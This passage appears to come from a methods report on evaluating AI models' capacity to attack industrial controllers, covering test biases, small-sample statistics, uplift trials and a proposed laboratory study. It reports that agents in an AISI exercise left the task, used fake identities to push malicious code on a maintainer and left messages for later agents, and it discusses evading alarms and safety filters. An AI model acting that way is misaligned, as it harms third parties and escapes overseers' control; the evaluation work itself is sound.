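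Many tests start with the agent already on the target's network. This is reasonable for studying what happens after a break-in, but the success rate then estimates all or part of *c* in the earlier formula, not the chance that an outsider succeeds.

Evaluations without defenders are less informative about well-run plants than about neglected ones. In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether a model could avoid setting off a monitoring system. In July 2026, AISI reported that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Success on such a range is little evidence that a model could attack a refinery with a security team, though it is better evidence for a small town's PLC that has no alarms and no one watching it.

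Evaluations that don't penalize setting off alarms also overstate how well agents that need many actions would perform. Zhou and colleagues report that successful runs in PLCBench took a median of 38 actions for GPT-5.5 and 76 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose each action had an independent 2% chance of alerting staff. A 38-action attack would go unnoticed 46% of the time (0.98³⁸), and a 76-action attack only 22% of the time. An operator who responded to alerts would therefore widen the gap between the two models.

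An evaluation's objective may also fall short of physical damage. PLCBench's single-tank objective, for example, was below the level that triggers the protection, so achieving it doesn't show that the agent could have made the tank overflow.

### Conditions that make tests understate it

Testers limit the amount of text a model can process, partly to save money and partly to keep results comparable over time. When AISI measured how long a task models can complete, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the lower limit. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. An attacker with enough money would not have this limit. AISI also used simple software around the model and believes better software would raise the scores.

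Safety rules can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues told their agents not to crash the PLC, change its program or run a continuous loop of commands to hold the process in place. The Iranian-affiliated group that attacked American PLCs in 2026 changed controllers' programs. PLCBench therefore excluded a method real attackers have used, and its 31% overall success rate may understate how often an attacker who ignores such rules would succeed.

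Most automated tests also leave out the person who would use the model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations have mostly measured how well AI solves hacking challenges without human players. An expert could spot a false lead that an agent would follow until its budget ran out. Ghanem describes AISI sessions in which a specialist gives an agent hints during a task. These sessions show how close the agent was to succeeding, but they don't produce a success rate because the result depends on the specialist and the hints.

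A test result also applies only to the model version tested. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a range that the earlier one could not. Smaller version differences can be easy to miss. For example, PLCBench used Kimi K2.6 rather than K2.7 in its single-tank runs on the software PLC.

A test with no defenders and a tight budget may overstate the danger to a guarded refinery today and understate the danger to an exposed pump next year, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

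### Agents that leave the task

A model can reach a test's goal without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. In 10 runs, agents went outside the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

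One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, similarly saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target. A tester who misses this may count one discovery as several successes. Restoring every machine between runs helps, but it would not have removed the materials that AISI's agents left on the public internet.

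AISI's mistakes contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible for the agent to solve within its scope. If the agent had stopped, the tester might have recorded this as a lack of skill. Zhou's team guarded against this problem by using a script to check that every objective was achievable.

Cheating makes a score less useful as a measure of one skill, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. A real attacker would willingly use a stolen password or a trick the testers hadn't planned for. Evaluators could therefore report two success rates, one for attempts that stayed within the task and one for all attempts. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, so the incident is weak evidence of how often they would behave this way elsewhere.

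### Testers with something to sell

Security companies run many of the industrial tests and often sell protection against the danger they measure. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only one of the 18 models the company tested could carry out a full attack, but argues that this is "not the threshold for danger", because a model that can do part of an intrusion also helps attackers. That argument is sound, but by this standard almost any result would support buying more defences, so the count of one in 18 deserves more weight than the company's interpretation of it.

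Selection can make results misleading even when nobody has tampered with them. Hack The Box, a cyber security training company, reported completion rates in a hacking competition of 73.3% for teams using AI agents and 46% for human-only teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. The company did not assign teams to these groups at random. Teams able to set up agents for a competition may have been better hackers anyway, which could account for some or all of the 27-point gap.

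A company with a product to sell can still produce accurate results, and it may have equipment and expertise that universities lack, as Booz Allen did with its laboratory factory. Its findings are more useful if it names the models, reports every attempt and lets someone without a commercial interest choose some of the tasks.

### What ten attempts can show

The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If the true rate were below this range, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above the range, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. The interval assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if agents can share materials.

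Ten failures in ten attempts don't prove that a model can't do the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 2.5% when *p* is about 31%. An attacker using a model with that success rate might succeed against three of ten similar targets. To rule out success rates above 1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 370 attempts, all of them failures. A full-length attempt on AISI's office network with Claude Opus cost about $85, so 370 would cost about $31,000.

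Small samples make it hard to compare two versions of a model. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished the office network in three of ten attempts, and the newer version did so in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI has other evidence of improvement, including the first completion of Cooling Tower, but the rise from three to six adds little to it.

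A tester also learns less from repeating a task than from trying new ones. Kimi K2.7 succeeded in nine of 48 PLCBench runs, but all nine came from four of the 16 pairings of controller and process. Treating the 48 runs as independent gives an interval of about 9% to 33% for the success rate. Zhou and colleagues kept the three runs of each pairing together in their calculation and got a wider interval, from 4.2% to 37.5%.

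### A model for trials with people

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped novices do laboratory work related to producing a virus. The trial's design is useful here, but its results are not evidence about industrial systems, because biology experiments require manual skills that aren't needed to send commands to a pump.

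The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, which is the right comparison for measuring uplift. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results. They used models without safety classifiers, so the results don't reflect the effect of that layer of filtering.

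Hong's team registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a model, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups before assessment. The funders, including the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the advisory board and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

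Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

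Recording results at each stage recovered some of the lost information. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although this analysis was exploratory. A trial on industrial equipment should also record results at each stage, and a large pilot could show whether almost all participants will fail.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring results. Over the eight weeks, people without a model grew more confident that one would have helped them, while people with a model grew less confident that it had helped.

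### Comparable trials in cyber security

The closest equivalent in cyber security is a RAND trial that AISI commissioned. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to attempt three multi-step attacks on computer systems and gave a randomly chosen half access to AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hack The Box, by contrast, found that experienced teams gained most. RAND's comparison is more trustworthy because RAND assigned AI access at random, but neither result is enough to establish who gains more.

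Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those tasks provided little evidence about uplift. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND suggests that AI gave them basic skills, motivation or both, which kept them trying. If so, models may increase *N*, the number of people who attempt attacks, as well as their chance of success.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got despite the models' safeguards. It can't show how much more the same people would have achieved without refusals.

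The result also went out of date quickly. Participants in the original trial used 2025 models as chatbots and had up to eight hours. Four weeks after the trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Claude Code, a tool that runs Claude as an agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at a total cost of less than $20.

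The second study had no novice participants. The researchers wrote simple prompts and stepped in when a process froze, and they infer that anyone able to install the tool could have done the same. That is plausible for these challenges, which had no active defenders. The study also suggests that researchers could keep trials current by reusing the results of the group without AI and repeating only the part with models, as long as the tasks stay the same and their solutions stay private. This would lose some of the benefit of random assignment, since the two groups would no longer take part at the same time.

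A trial can also use fewer people by testing each of them both with and without AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of whether AI helps software developers repair security flaws, uses this crossover design and aims for 60 participants. The design suits short repair tasks but would work less well for an attack on a single water system, because someone who had already succeeded with a model would know how to do it again without one.

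### A study that could separate the limits

The best evidence on whether models help people cause physical harm would come from a trial in which human participants attack hardware-in-the-loop equipment. PLCBench used this kind of equipment but had no human attackers. The participants in RAND's study worked on ordinary computer systems.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for these trials because the word doesn't specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. Researchers should state all three before starting a trial on industrial systems. In such a trial, participants might try to interrupt a simulated town's water supply for an hour through a real PLC while an operator tries to restore it.

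Researchers would randomly give participants one of four sets of tools:

1. The internet without AI.
2. The internet and an open-weight model.
3. Both of these and a commercial model with its filters on.
4. The same tools with the commercial model's filters off.

Half of the participants in each group would be novices and half would be control engineers. Half of the novices and half of the engineers would start with a connection to the PLC, and the rest would start outside a copy of a utility's office network. This factorial design would test every combination of the factors, using 16 smaller groups (4 × 2 × 2).

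| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model against no AI | Uplift that no commercial developer can prevent by filtering |
| Filtered commercial model against open-weight model | Extra help that gets past the filter |
| Filters off against filters on | Help that the filter withholds from people who can also use an open-weight model |
| Access given against not given | How much this network's defences reduce success |
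| Novices' uplift against engineers' uplift | Which of them the model helps more |

Researchers can randomly assign tools and starting points, but they cannot randomly assign engineering experience. Differences in performance between novices and engineers may therefore reflect age, motivation or other traits as well as skill.

None of these comparisons measures the capability limit directly. To do that, the researchers could add a team with the best tools and full knowledge of the equipment. Suppose that novices who start outside the network with a filtered model succeed 1.2% of the time. Their success rate rises to 3% with the filters off, or to 12% if they are instead given access to the network. The expert team, starting from outside, succeeds 9% of the time. Removing each limit alone then multiplies the success rate by 2.5 for filtering, 10 for access and 7.5 for capability. The capability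 figure would be somewhat too high if the team's expertise also helped it get into the network.

These rates are invented, but they show why a trial needs groups that start at the PLC. A trial would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.2% and 3% at the 5% significance level. If the filter had the same proportional effect on people who start at the PLC, their rates would be 12% and 30%, and about 80 people per group would be enough. The researchers could then use the outside groups mainly to measure how many people reach the PLC.

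Sixteen groups of 80 would still need 1,280 people, about eight times as many as RAND had. Combining novices and engineers when comparing filters would reduce the number of people needed, but it could hide the fact that a filter stops novices and barely slows engineers. A smaller study could include only novices, since any enabling effect is likely to be largest among them.

### Why the trial must stay in a laboratory

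In this trial, "access not given" has to mean starting outside a copy of a network, because even a failed attempt to break into a real utility could disrupt its equipment. Claude disabled a PLC by mistake in Forescout's test. A laboratory can replace a PLC, but a town may be without water while its utility looks for a spare. The people who depend on the utility would not have agreed to take part, and researchers can't restore a real water system to the same starting state for each participant.

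The unfiltered groups need the strictest containment. After its incident, AISI decided that evaluators should have to justify giving agents internet access, and that monitoring should be able to block out-of-scope actions as they happen. In an industrial trial, participants could have read-only web access on a separate computer, while the agent's machine connected only to the model and the test network. The results would also need careful handling. For example, Zhou and colleagues plan to publish their evaluation methods and overall results but withhold the exact commands that worked on the commercial PLCs.

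Laboratory tests can't measure every number in the formula. Tests with paid volunteers don't measure how many people would attempt a real attack, and a replica of one network can't represent every utility. Estimating *a* for the plants that attackers would choose also requires scans of exposed equipment and records of real break-ins.
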